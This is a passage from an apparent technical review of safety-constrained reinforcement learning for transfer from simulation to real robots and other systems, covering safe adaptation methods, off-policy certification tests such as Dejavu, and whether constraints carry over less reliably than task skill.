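The best hardware data is for constraints that robots can easily measure. As and colleagues chose to constrain the Go1's joint angles partly because its sensors measure them accurately. Contact with a person or a fragile object may matter more, but measuring it can require extra sensors or someone to review video of every run.

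Other hardware results cover only part of what was constrained or penalized in training. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) heavily penalizes a four-legged robot in training for exceeding its joint limits, but its real-world results measure only how well the robot follows speed commands and withstands pushes. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports joint measurements from a Unitree G1 humanoid, averaged over three walking runs. Average acceleration can be low even when short peaks exceed the limit, and those peaks may damage a motor.

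Reports of successful transfer are also hard to interpret. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Nav*, report that a shielded policy for a four-legged robot transferred zero-shot to real cluttered scenes after about an hour of training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes a policy that transferred directly from simulation to Bolt, a two-legged robot with pointed feet. A robot can cross a room or keep walking while exceeding a limit, so these successes don't show whether the policies stayed within their constraints.

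Even a direct count of violations can fail to show how serious they are. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that the share of time over a limit doesn't distinguish a brief, slight excess from a long, large one. The race car's cost function avoids part of this problem by penalizing collisions more at higher speeds.

A few trials can reveal a large failure, but they can't establish safety. The policy from the earlier example has no cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10%. Five trials would miss the costly episodes 59% of the time, and ten would miss them 35% of the time. The evidence that domain randomization failed on the car and the Go1 is therefore stronger than the evidence that SPiDR is safe.

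*Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs for Sim2Real Transfer Learning* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2022) proves results about a robust CMDP that also rewards the agent for moving towards a stable state. Despite its title, the paper contains no experiments in simulation or on a robot.

Published failures are scarce too, and most of those on hardware involve the methods that researchers compare with their own. Research groups have little reason to publish a new method that failed, or to risk an expensive robot measuring how often a method fails. The comparison methods may also receive less tuning, as RAMU did on the Go1. Published trials may therefore understate how often new methods break their constraints on real robots and exaggerate their advantage over older methods.

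## Can a policy adapt to new dynamics without exceeding its budget on the way?

A policy that keeps learning after deployment would have to be safe only on the floor the robot is driving on, not on every possible floor, so it could keep much of the reward that worst-case training gives up. But it can learn about the new dynamics only by acting in them, and it has the least information about them when it takes its first actions.

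Cautious actions may also reveal little. A robot that brakes gently, at 5 m/s², stops in the same distance on every floor with a friction coefficient above about 0.51, so even after a hundred gentle stops it can't tell a coefficient of 0.6 from one of 0.8. Braking as hard as possible would reveal the difference, but near a hazard the robot could slide into it. The robot could instead skid deliberately in the middle of an open floor. Methods for safe adaptation differ mostly in how they limit the harm from these early, informative actions.

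### Starting with weak motors

One approach lets the robot make its mistakes while it is too weak to do much damage. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, capped the torque of a robot arm's motors at a low value and raised the cap as the arm's safety record improved. Let $p$ be the share of time steps on which the robot breaks a safety rule, such as tilting a cup too far. If the worst possible damage is proportional to the cap $T$, expected damage stays within a limit $D$ as long as

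$$p\,T \le D.$$

With $D = 0.5$, a robot that breaks the rule at every step may use 0.5 N·m of torque, and one that breaks it on 20% of steps may use 2.5 N·m. But a higher cap can itself make the robot less safe, and so can the next policy update. The method allows for both:

1. Run the policy for a few episodes and measure $p$.
2. Add the share of actions in which the policy asked for more torque than the cap allowed. A higher cap would change these actions, and the method assumes that all of them would become unsafe.
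3. Add an estimate of the share of actions that the policy update will change, again assuming that all of them become unsafe.
4. Divide $D$ by the total to get the new cap, but raise the cap by at most 5% at a time.

Suppose $p$ is 0.2 and the cap cut off 10% of actions. Step 3 adds about 0.126 with the update size that Held and colleagues used. These three numbers add up to 0.426, so the cap can rise to at most 1.17 N·m instead of 2.5 N·m.

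In simulation, Held and colleagues reduced the arm's masses and damping by a factor of 10 to 100 after training. With the full method, expected damage stayed within the limit, while an arm with a fixed torque cap of 3 N·m exceeded it in the first iterations. Leaving out step 2 or step 3 also led to violations. The full method still exceeded the limit in some trials with other damage limits, which they attribute to measuring $p$ from small batches of episodes. The method is also slow. Raising the torque cap from 0.1 to 3 N·m at 5% per update takes at least 70 updates, or nearly an hour of robot time.

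Held and colleagues then ran the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to swirl a cup without tipping it. Expected damage stayed within the limit in all three runs. This "damage" is only the product $pT$, so they also filled the cup with almonds and counted how many spilled. The robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in 8.3 minutes, compared with 18.2 without the torque limits.

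However, the physical test started in violation of the method's safety condition. The starting cap should be below $D$, so that even a robot that is unsafe at every step stays within the limit. The real arm had so much friction that it needed a starting cap of 1.8 N·m, but $D$ was only 1.3. If more than 72% of the first steps had been unsafe, the robot would have exceeded the limit immediately.

Weak motors also help less when the budget counts unsafe steps. A slow robot that drifts into a hazard does little damage, but it may take longer to get out, and each extra step there counts against the budget.

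### Planning for the worst predictions

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, leave the robot at full strength and make its planning cautious. Their method, CARL, trains several neural networks to predict the next state and whether it will be catastrophic. The training simulators differ in some hidden property, such as the width of a car, so the networks learn to predict a range of outcomes. In the new environment, a planner gives each possible sequence of actions $A$ the score

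$$R(A) - \lambda\, g(A),$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. For each planned step, CARL finds the share of networks that predict a catastrophe, and $g$ is the sum of these shares.

Suppose a tight turn has a predicted reward of 10, a wide turn has 8, and $\lambda = 10$. If two of five networks predict that the car will clip the corner at one step of the tight turn, the tight turn's score falls to 6, and the car takes the wide turn. The networks keep training on what happens to the car, so the range of their predictions narrows and the planner becomes less cautious where caution proves unnecessary.

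All the tests were in simulation. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained on cars up to 0.10 wide and tested on cars up to 0.20 wide, with ten episodes to adapt. At the greatest width, the other methods touched the edge of the road in nearly every episode. CARL touched it much less often and was the only method to complete the turn.

CARL failed on a pole-balancing task with a larger shift, where the training poles were 0.4 to 0.8 long and the longest test pole was 2.5. Every method dropped the pole or ran off the rail in nearly every episode, although CARL delayed the failure. The networks had seen only short poles, so they may all have made the same errors on long ones. SPiDR's penalty has the same weakness because it also relies on disagreement between models.

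A second version of CARL needs no labels for catastrophic states. It scores each plan by the average of the worst half of its predicted rewards. When Zhang and colleagues tested this version on a simulated hand that rotates two balls, it dropped the balls more often than a method that adapted without caution, so avoiding low reward can be a poor way to avoid danger.

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) uses a form of safe Bayesian optimization to search among many policies prepared in simulation. The simulator provides a first estimate of each policy's reward and safety. After each trial on the robot, the method updates its estimates for that policy and similar ones, then picks the most promising policy that it still predicts to be safe. For example, if a fast policy passes closer to an obstacle than the simulator predicted, the method lowers its safety estimates for other fast policies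 that the robot hasn't tried. Kaushik and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a physical robot, and report that it found good policies within minutes while keeping violations low. The search can succeed only if at least one of the prepared policies is safe on the real robot, and the first trial relies entirely on the simulator's estimates.

### A guide that takes over

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) first trains a policy called the guide to move around safely in a simulator, with no task to complete. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. The student controls the robot until it incurs its first cost, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. The student also earns extra reward for acting like the guide. The Lagrange multiplier sets the size of this bonus, so the bonus shrinks as the student becomes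 safer.

This works only if the budget allows some cost. Suppose the student drives into a hazard, and the guide needs ten steps to leave it and then avoids all others. The episode's total cost is about 11, which is within a budget of 25. The guide can't help if the first contact is a serious accident.

On three Safety Gym navigation tasks, with ten runs each, the average cost stayed within budget throughout the student's training. A version that reduced the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule exceeded the budget on the two harder tasks. The student broke the constraint early in training when it acted alone. When only the guide acted, the robot was safe, but the student didn't learn a safe policy that did the task well.

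Yang and colleagues proved that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real environment, assuming everything that affects cost is the same in both. The proof therefore covers a new goal but not a slippery floor, and their tests changed only the task. The proof also covers only a guide acting alone. A guide that takes over from a student moving at full speed may face a situation it never met in training.

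#### When the physics also changes

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop the assumption that the dynamics stay the same. They disturb the guide's actions during training, for example by blending in random noise, so that it learns to stay safe when the robot doesn't move as intended. They prove that if a guide is safe under all dynamics within some distance $\delta$ of the simulator, and the real dynamics are within that distance, then the guide is also safe in the real environment. But there is no general rule for how much noise produces a given $\delta$.

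They tested the guides alone under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its training value. The next table compares the ordinary guide with the noise-trained guide that had the lowest worst-case cost on each task.

| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary guide, average cost | Ordinary guide, worst cost | Noise-trained guide, average cost | Noise-trained guide, worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
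| One fixed hazard | 5 | 316.7 | 805.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Five moving hazards | 8 | 268.6 | 862.6 | 21.5 | 91.3 |
| Eight moving hazards and eight vases | 25 | 89.3 | 536.9 | 34.2 | 89.7 |

("Moving" means that the hazards change places between training epochs.)

Noise made the guide safe under all 64 combinations on the simplest task. On the other two tasks, no guide met the limit even on average, whatever the type or amount of disturbance. The table also makes the method look better than it is, because it shows only the best of six noise levels. On the simplest task, another level produced a guide with an average cost of 438.1, higher than without noise. Zubia and colleagues trained only one guide per setting, so luck in training may explain some of these differences.

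A noise-trained guide then taught a student on a robot with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. The robot was close to safe from the first epoch, unlike with an ordinary guide. But a guide that is safe on its own can still be bad at rescuing the student. One guide had low costs across most of the 64 combinations but left the student with very high costs in some of them. A guide that stands still is also safe, but the student learns nothing useful from it.

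Both methods keep the same takeover rule throughout training, whereas *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) loosens its rule as the student improves. In the paper's highway simulation, a car incurs cost when its gap to another car is less than the distance it covers in 1.2 seconds, which is 30 m at 25 m/s. At that speed, a teacher with a takeover threshold of zero takes control as soon as the gap falls below 30 m, while one with a threshold of 0.5 waits until the gap is below 15 m. The threshold rises when takeovers have recently been rare.

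The method had 75% fewer crashes than a Lagrangian algorithm with no teacher. That comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from loosening the rule. Huang and colleagues also don't claim that the method always meets the constraint.

### Estimating the new conditions from recent steps

A policy can adapt without retraining if its input includes a record of recent experience. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, a network uses $N$ steps of real data to estimate the real system's properties for the policy. The average error of this estimate, $\epsilon(N)$, can push the cost over budget by up to $L_c\,\epsilon(N)$.

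To offset this excess, the policy starts out cautious. A second network predicts the range of possible costs for each action, and the policy at first uses only the upper part of that range, then more of it as $N$ grows. The policy stays within budget if this caution lowers the cost by at least $L_c\,\epsilon(N)$. With $L_c = 50$, an error of 0.1 requires a reduction of 5 units, and an error of 0.02 requires a reduction of 1.

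The proof shows that a sufficient level of caution exists after more than some minimum number of real steps. It doesn't cover the earlier steps, when the estimate is worst. The designer also has to set the schedule in simulation, and the proof assumes that the real system lies within the range of the randomized simulators.

The tests used a Safety Gym navigation task and a simulated driving task, with 64 new environments for evaluation.

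| Training | Navigation cost (budget 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (budget 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Adversarial observations | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Estimated conditions with caution | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |

The adaptive policy was the only one within budget on both tasks. It also earned more reward than SPiDR, but it had data from the test environment, which SPiDR doesn't use. The driving rewards varied too much between runs to rank the methods.

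Another test on the navigation task ran the policy without the initial caution. It started over budget, and its cost fell only as it gathered experience. With the caution, its cost stayed within budget throughout. These results are for conditions that are unknown but fixed, so they don't cover a road that freezes halfway through a trip.

#### A limit on every episode

SCARED, a method by Moeini and colleagues, learns where unseen obstacles are from its own record of costs. It applies the budget to each episode of adaptation separately. Suppose the budget is 25 and the first three episodes have costs of 40, 20 and 10. The average is 23.3, so a constraint on the average would allow the dangerous first episode. SCARED penalizes only episodes that are over budget and raises the multiplier according to the worst one.

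The policy also receives the budget as an input, so an operator can change the budget without retraining. In simulation, larger budgets led to higher rewards, and the highest cost in any episode stayed close to the chosen budget. Two comparison methods that retrain their networks during adaptation didn't respond to the budget in this way.

Moeini and colleagues proved that their training rule leads to the best policy within budget if training converges and strong duality holds. The proof covers the training tasks, so the low costs in new environments are an experimental result. In those experiments, the positions of obstacles and goals or the target speed changed, but the dynamics did not, so the results don't show whether the same record of costs would be enough for a policy to adapt safely to a slippery floor.

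### Forecasting each patient's glucose

The runtime filter in the diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues adapts to each patient but leaves the policy unchanged. Its forecaster contains several networks, each of which predicts a glucose curve. For a new patient, it finds the weighted mix of these curves that best fits the patient's past readings. Before each recommendation, the filter, which they call a shield, does the following:

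1. Take the insulin doses that the policy rates most highly, and pair each with every possible meal size.
2. Forecast the patient's glucose after each combination.
3. Penalize combinations that would take glucose below 80 mg/dL or above an upper limit somewhat under 180.
4. Choose a recommendation at random, using the policy's probabilities after the penalties.

If glucose falls below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates, whatever the forecast.

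The table shows how many percentage points the shield added to time in range for patients the policy had never treated.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPOLag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
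| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

With the shield, 14 of these 24 combinations met the study's safety thresholds for both time in range and the risk index, up from two without it. However, glucose became more variable for three algorithms in patients without a pump. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse. It responded to high glucose with too much insulin, then to the resulting low with extra food, which pushed glucose up again.

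PCPO, the policy that had learned little in training, hardly improved. The shield lowers the probability of a dangerous recommendation but doesn't rule it out. For example, if a poor policy assigns a probability of 99% to a harmful dose and 1% to a safe one, and the penalty divides the odds of the harmful dose by about 150, the policy would still recommend the harmful dose 40% of the time.

The shield's guarantee depends on how accurate the forecasts are. If a forecast has at least a 99% chance of never overestimating glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, then a recommendation with a forecast above 80 has at least a 99% chance of keeping the patient above 70. The forecaster's average error over two hours was 2.8 mg/dL, but an average doesn't show how often the error exceeds 10. Even with a 1% risk in each two-hour period, the chance of at least one failure in a day is about 11% if the periods are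 independent.

The guarantee also doesn't cover every recommendation. The shield lets some combinations through despite their penalty, and it turns off its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. The simulator rejects insulin below 70, but between 70 and 80 the policy can recommend a dose that the shield doesn't check against a forecast.

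All these results come from simulated patients. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong. The forecaster also needs past readings from each new patient, so someone has to manage that patient's glucose safely before the shield can be fitted.

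## Can a policy be shown to be safe before it acts in the new environment?

A policy that adapts on the robot has to take its first actions before anyone has measured their safety costs there. Sometimes, though, another policy, such as an older controller due for replacement, is already running safely in the same environment. Engineers can use its records of costs under the real dynamics to estimate the cost of a new policy before it runs there.

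### Reweighting another policy's records

Suppose a robot passes two hazards in each episode and brakes either early or late at each one. The current policy brakes late 20% of the time, and a proposed replacement would do so 40% of the time. On this floor, braking late always adds one unsafe step and braking early adds none. The engineer doesn't know this and has only records of 100 episodes under the current policy.

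The importance weight of an action is the candidate's probability of taking it divided by the current policy's probability. Here it is $0.4/0.2 = 2$ for braking late and $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ for braking early. The weight at the second hazard is the product of the weights of the actions taken at the first and second hazards. Each unsafe step is then multiplied by the weight at that step.

| Braking at the two hazards | Episodes | Weight at first hazard | Weight at second hazard | Weighted cost |
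|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, early | 64 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| Late, early | 16 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Early, late | 16 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Late, late | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The average weighted cost is $(16 \times 2 + 16 \times 1.5 + 4 \times 6)/100 = 0.8$. This equals the candidate's actual average cost, since it would brake late at each of two hazards 40% of the time. The current policy's average is 0.4.

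In general, for a current policy $\pi$ and a candidate $\pi'$,

$$J_c(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t w_t c_t\Big], \qquad w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\pi'(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

The formula doesn't contain the dynamics $P$, so the engineer doesn't need a model of the floor's friction. The transition probabilities cancel when a path's probability under one policy is divided by its probability under the other, because both policies run on the same floor.

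However, the weights can become huge. If the candidate were just 1% more likely than the current policy to take each recorded action, the weight after 1,000 steps would be $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and a few episodes could dominate the average. For long episodes, the method works well only if the two policies are very similar. The current policy must also sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. If the current policy never drives over a certain ramp, the records contain no data on what happens there.

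### The test from 2015

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on an untried policy's return from other policies' records. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the same researchers turned this bound into a test for replacing a policy:

1. Set aside a fifth of the recorded episodes for training and the rest for testing.
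2. Use the training episodes to choose one candidate.
3. Use the test episodes to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound is at least the required return. Otherwise, keep the current policy.

The method tests only one candidate policy because each test has up to a $\delta$ chance of accepting a bad policy. Testing two candidates on the same data could raise that chance to $2\delta$.

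Thomas and colleagues tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With a bound that makes no simplifying assumptions, the method could improve the policy after 900 episodes, or 400 with a precaution against overfitting. With an approximate bound based on resampling the data, it needed as few as 50 episodes. The method wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% that $\delta$ allowed.

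These tests guard against low reward, and missing data has the opposite effect when they are applied to cost. If the records lack some of the candidate policy's actions, the estimate of its return is too low, which makes a reward test more cautious. The same gap makes the estimate of its cost too low, which makes a dangerous policy look safe.

The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. The 2015 paper gave $2\delta$ as the upper limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ tests. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, that limit reaches 100% after 20 tests.

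### Testing while the data arrive

Dejavu, the method that Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, applies the idea to a cost budget and to an unlimited series of replacements. One test works as follows:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the current policy and penalizing it for moving far away. Then freeze it.
2. Run the current policy in the real environment for a batch of 32 or 64 episodes.
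3. Compute each episode's weighted cost, replacing any weight above a limit $w_{\max}$ with $w_{\max}$.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the average weighted cost. Promote the candidate, meaning that it replaces the current policy, if $U$ plus an allowance for costs after the recorded steps is at most $d$.
5. Otherwise, collect another batch, up to a maximum number of episodes.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the allowance in step 4 is only 0.004 for 1,000-step episodes but about 37 for 100-step episodes. The test can therefore work for 100-step episodes only if no cost can occur after the episode ends.

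An ordinary 95% bound holds for a sample size chosen in advance. An engineer who recomputed it after every batch and stopped at the first favourable result would have many chances to be misled by luck. Dejavu's bound holds at all sample sizes at once, which it achieves by treating the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with capital $K_0 = 1$ and bets before each episode that the weighted cost $X_n$ will be below the budget:

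$$K_n = K_{n-1}\Big(1 + \lambda_n\,\frac{d - X_n}{R}\Big).$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible weighted cost, and $\lambda_n$ is a stake chosen before the episode. The formula leaves out the small allowance. If the average weighted cost is at or above the budget, the gambler's capital can't grow on average. A theorem from 1939 then implies that the probability of the capital ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test promotes the candidate when the capital reaches 20. Running the same bets with other possible costs in place of $d$ gives the bound $U$, the highest cost that the bets haven't ruled out.

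#### One allowance for error, many tests

If every test had a 5% chance of error, the upper bound on the total chance of error would soon be too high to be useful. Dejavu therefore divides a single error allowance $\alpha$ into shares of $1/2$, $1/6$, $1/12$ and so on, which never add up to more than the whole allowance. Each policy in service gets one share for testing its possible replacements.

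With $\alpha = 0.075$, the initial policy's share is 0.0375. Dejavu tests the first candidate at a level of about 0.019 and reserves the rest for later candidates in case the first one fails. If the first candidate passes, its 0.019 carries over to the next policy's tests. This reuse is valid because the guarantee concerns whether Dejavu ever promotes an unsafe policy. If the promoted candidate was safe, the test made no such error, and if it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and later errors make no difference to it. As long as every promotion is followed by another, with no failed candidates in between, the level rises towards 0.048.

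When a candidate fails, the next one can be tested on the same records, which saves data. This is valid only if the levels are fixed before data collection begins and no candidate is trained on the records or chosen using the test results.

### Why a candidate near its budget needs so much data

Let $s$ be the candidate's slack, measured with the clipped weights, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of its weighted cost. Tangri and Calliess proved that the expected number of episodes needed for promotion is at least

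$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max\Big\{\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big),\ \frac{R-d}{s}\Big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is only slightly above 1 if $R$ is much larger than the budget. The next table works this out for a discounted budget of 8, a standard deviation of 10, and settings from their navigation test, in which $R$ is about 272 and the first test has $\alpha \approx 0.019$.

| Candidate's real cost return | Slack | Expected episodes, at least |
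|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 520 |
| 6 | 2 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1 | 2,100 |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 4,200 |
| 7.75 | 0.25 | 12,500 |
| 7.9 | 0.1 | 78,000 |

Even a candidate with no cost at all would need about 260 episodes. When the slack is large, halving it doubles the data needed. Close to the budget, the variance term dominates, and halving the slack quadruples the data needed. Constrained training makes this worse because it tends to produce policies that use their whole budget. An engineer can reduce the data needed by training candidates to a stricter budget in the simulator, at some loss of reward.

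A poor simulator affects the test only through the candidates it produces, because the weights come from the two policies and the costs come from the real environment. If an optimistic simulator predicts a cost of 6 for a candidate whose real cost is 7.5, the test needs at least 4,200 episodes instead of 1,050. If the real cost is 9, the candidate should fail, and the chance that it passes by luck is still at most $\alpha$. The compounding-error bound on the gap between simulated and real costs gives a minimum for the slack, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on that bound.

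### Three simulated tests

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a robot that runs under a speed limit, a robot that drives to goals among 16 hazards, and an agent that crosses a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The "production" environments were also simulated, and the training simulators were deliberately optimistic versions of them. For example, moves on the lake succeeded half the time in training but only 30% to 40% of the time in production.

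Each method ran 20 times per task, all starting from the same initial policies. Dejavu's total error allowance was 0.10, made up of 0.025 for the chance that the initial policy was unsafe and 0.075 for all later promotions.

Dejavu stayed within this allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. CPO, which learned directly in production, earned the most reward but often put unsafe policies into use. The 2015 method was safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. Comparing it with Dejavu doesn't isolate the benefit of Dejavu's test, because the two methods also differed in training. The 2015 method trained its candidate policies on a small amount of production data, while Dejavu trained its candidates in a simulator.

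SPiDR was safe too, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight by trying several values in the production environments. On a physical robot, those trials could have caused the violations that the method is meant to prevent.

Twenty runs are too few to confirm an error rate of 10%, because a method with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Dejavu also needed a lot of data, averaging 8.65 million production steps per run on the navigation task. At 50 steps per second, that would take two days of continuous driving.

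### When the guarantee may not hold

**A safe policy must already exist.** On the running and navigation tasks, the initial policy came from a simulator with a much stricter budget and was chosen by checking it under the most adverse production settings. On the lake, it was a fixed policy that favoured one action. All three policies then ran in production to confirm that they were safe, so Dejavu can't certify the first policy in a new place without running it. An older controller can serve as the initial policy only if the engineer knows its action probabilities and it varies its actions, since a controller that always brakes at the same point provides no data on braking later.

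**The proof requires the weights to stay below the clipping limit.** Without clipping, the average weight is exactly 1. After clipping, it was 0.80 on the running task, 0.92 on navigation and 0.98 on the lake, so some weights did exceed the limit and the proof doesn't strictly cover these experiments. Clipping can only lower the cost estimate. If it removed the same average weight at every step, all of it from unsafe steps, the estimate could be too low by 20, 8 and 1.3 units, compared with budgets of 5, 8 and 1.4. The real error was probably much smaller, but the policies' measured safety is still better evidence here than the theorem.

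Clipping each action's weight separately would be worse. With a limit of 1 per action, the estimate could never exceed the current policy's cost, however dangerous the candidate policy was.

**Episodes must be independent.** A robot whose battery drains from one run to the next breaks this assumption, and so does a factory process that never resets.

**The dynamics must stay fixed.** Suppose wear slowly raises a candidate policy's true cost from 15 to 31 while the test collects data. The average, 23, is within a budget of 25, but the policy would be unsafe when it starts work because its cost would by then be 31. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) found that slow changes can be more deceptive than fast ones and make methods that ignore them more likely to deploy unsafe policies. Its test allows for change, but only if performance follows a smooth trend. Tangri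 and Calliess leave changing dynamics to future work.

### Other tests before deployment

Several recent tests run in a simulator, so they don't need data recorded from a safe policy. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) search for the conditions under which a factory controller fails, then use a network to predict its risk. They set a safety margin for the prediction using the measured failure rates of 500 other policies. The outcome is a decision to deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller.

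In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The share rose to 7.2% when operating conditions differed from the assumed ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Recalibrating as conditions changed reduced the share at 30% to 9.2%. An inaccurate simulator directly weakens this guarantee, unlike Dejavu's.

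*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* draws random starting states and disturbances in a simulator and accepts a policy only if none of them causes a violation. About 460 trials without a violation are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that violations occur in at most 1% of cases drawn the same way. A Lagrangian policy for a simulated quadrotor failed, violating its constraints in 48% of cases.

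The policies that passed verification at the end of training also worked on a real cart-pole and quadrotor, though the hardware tests measured tracking and completion time, not violation rates. Two quadrotor policies from an earlier stage, verified for a smaller range of starting states, failed to complete their route in a more detailed simulator. The route may have taken them outside that range.

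Other methods combine real data with simulated or synthetic data. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs a few trials both in simulation and in reality, and uses the difference to correct the average from many simulated trials. If the simulated cost averages 18, and real costs in the paired trials are on average 5 higher than simulated ones, the corrected estimate is 23. The method needed over 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials for a similar bound, but the candidate policy still has to run on the robot before anyone knows whether it is safe. *PERRY* (2025) uses both real and synthetic data to compute confidence intervals for an untried policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a safe policy's data, as Dejavu does, and uses part of it to improve the policy and part to keep the new policy's risk at a chosen level.

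## Do constraints carry over less reliably than task skill?

In a new environment, a policy can do its task badly, exceed its cost budget, or both. On the slippery floor, the braking robot lost only about 3% of its working time, but its unsafe steps rose from 0 to 33. Results like this suggest that policies learn tasks more robustly than constraints.

A policy can keep nearly all of its reward in a new environment while breaking its constraint. In the Car-Run task, for example, false sensor readings raised a policy's reward by 11% while making 92% of its steps unsafe. A stronger claim is that policies usually lose more of the safety they learned than of the skill they learned. Testing this claim requires choosing the new environments without regard to their effect on safety and having a way to compare a loss of reward with a rise in constraint cost.

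### How a budget exaggerates the difference

Suppose a policy reaches 20 goals per episode and takes 25 unsafe steps, exactly its limit. On a new floor, both numbers get 20% worse, to 16 goals and 30 unsafe steps. An experimenter would probably report that the reward fell somewhat and that the policy became unsafe, although both numbers changed by the same percentage.

The designer could instead have asked for the fewest unsafe steps among policies that reach at least 20 goals, and training could have produced the same policy. On the new floor, that policy would fail its task requirement, and the experimenter would report that its cost rose somewhat. Constraints therefore seem less reliable partly because the cost has a strict limit and the reward doesn't.

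The effect is larger when experimenters count failures over many environments. Suppose reward and cost each change randomly on new floors, following a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20%. A policy at its cost budget would then exceed it on half the floors. If the task counts as failed only when reward falls by more than half, the policy would fail it on about 0.6% of floors.

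Comparing percentages doesn't solve the problem, because costs often start near zero. For example, the attack by Fan and colleagues on a simulated car raised its cost from 0.01 to 11.93, more than a thousandfold. If the cost had started at 1, the same final value would have been only a twelvefold increase, even though the car under attack would have been just as dangerous.

### What a fair test would measure

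A fairer comparison asks how much of the achievable skill and safety a policy keeps. It requires running four policies in the new environment:

- the transferred policy, $\pi$;
- a policy trained in the new environment with the same budget, $\pi'$;
- an untrained policy, $\pi_0$;
- a policy trained in the new environment for reward alone, $\pi_u$.

The shares of skill and safety that the transferred policy keeps are then

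$$K_r = \frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_0)}{J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi_0)}, \qquad K_c = \frac{J_c(\pi_u) - J_c(\pi)}{J_c(\pi_u) - J_c(\pi')}.$$

Each share is 1 if the transferred policy does as well as one trained in the new environment. $K_r$ is 0 if the transferred policy has no more skill than an untrained policy, and $K_c$ is 0 if it is no safer than a policy that ignores cost. Including $\pi'$ matters because the new environment may be harder. If every policy reaches fewer goals there, the drop isn't evidence of poor transfer.

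If $\pi'$ reaches 20 goals with 25 unsafe steps, $\pi_0$ reaches no goals, and $\pi_u$ takes 65 unsafe steps, then the policy that fell to 16 goals and rose to 30 unsafe steps has $K_r = 16/20 = 0.8$ and $K_c = 35/40 = 0.875$. It kept a larger share of its safety than of its task skill, even though it is over budget.

The answer still depends on the reference policies. If $\pi_u$ had a cost of 45 instead of 65, $K_c$ would be 0.75 and the comparison would reverse. Experimenters should therefore choose the reference policies before they see the results, and preferably try more than one. $K_r$ can also exceed 1 when the transferred policy earns extra reward by exceeding the cost budget.

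Training must also give both abilities the same chance to generalize. If the goals move during training but the hazards don't, a failure to avoid moved hazards is better evidence about the training layouts than about constraints. The experimenter should test changes to the goals, the hazards and the robot itself, and report both shares for each environment and training run.

### Why constraints might carry over worse

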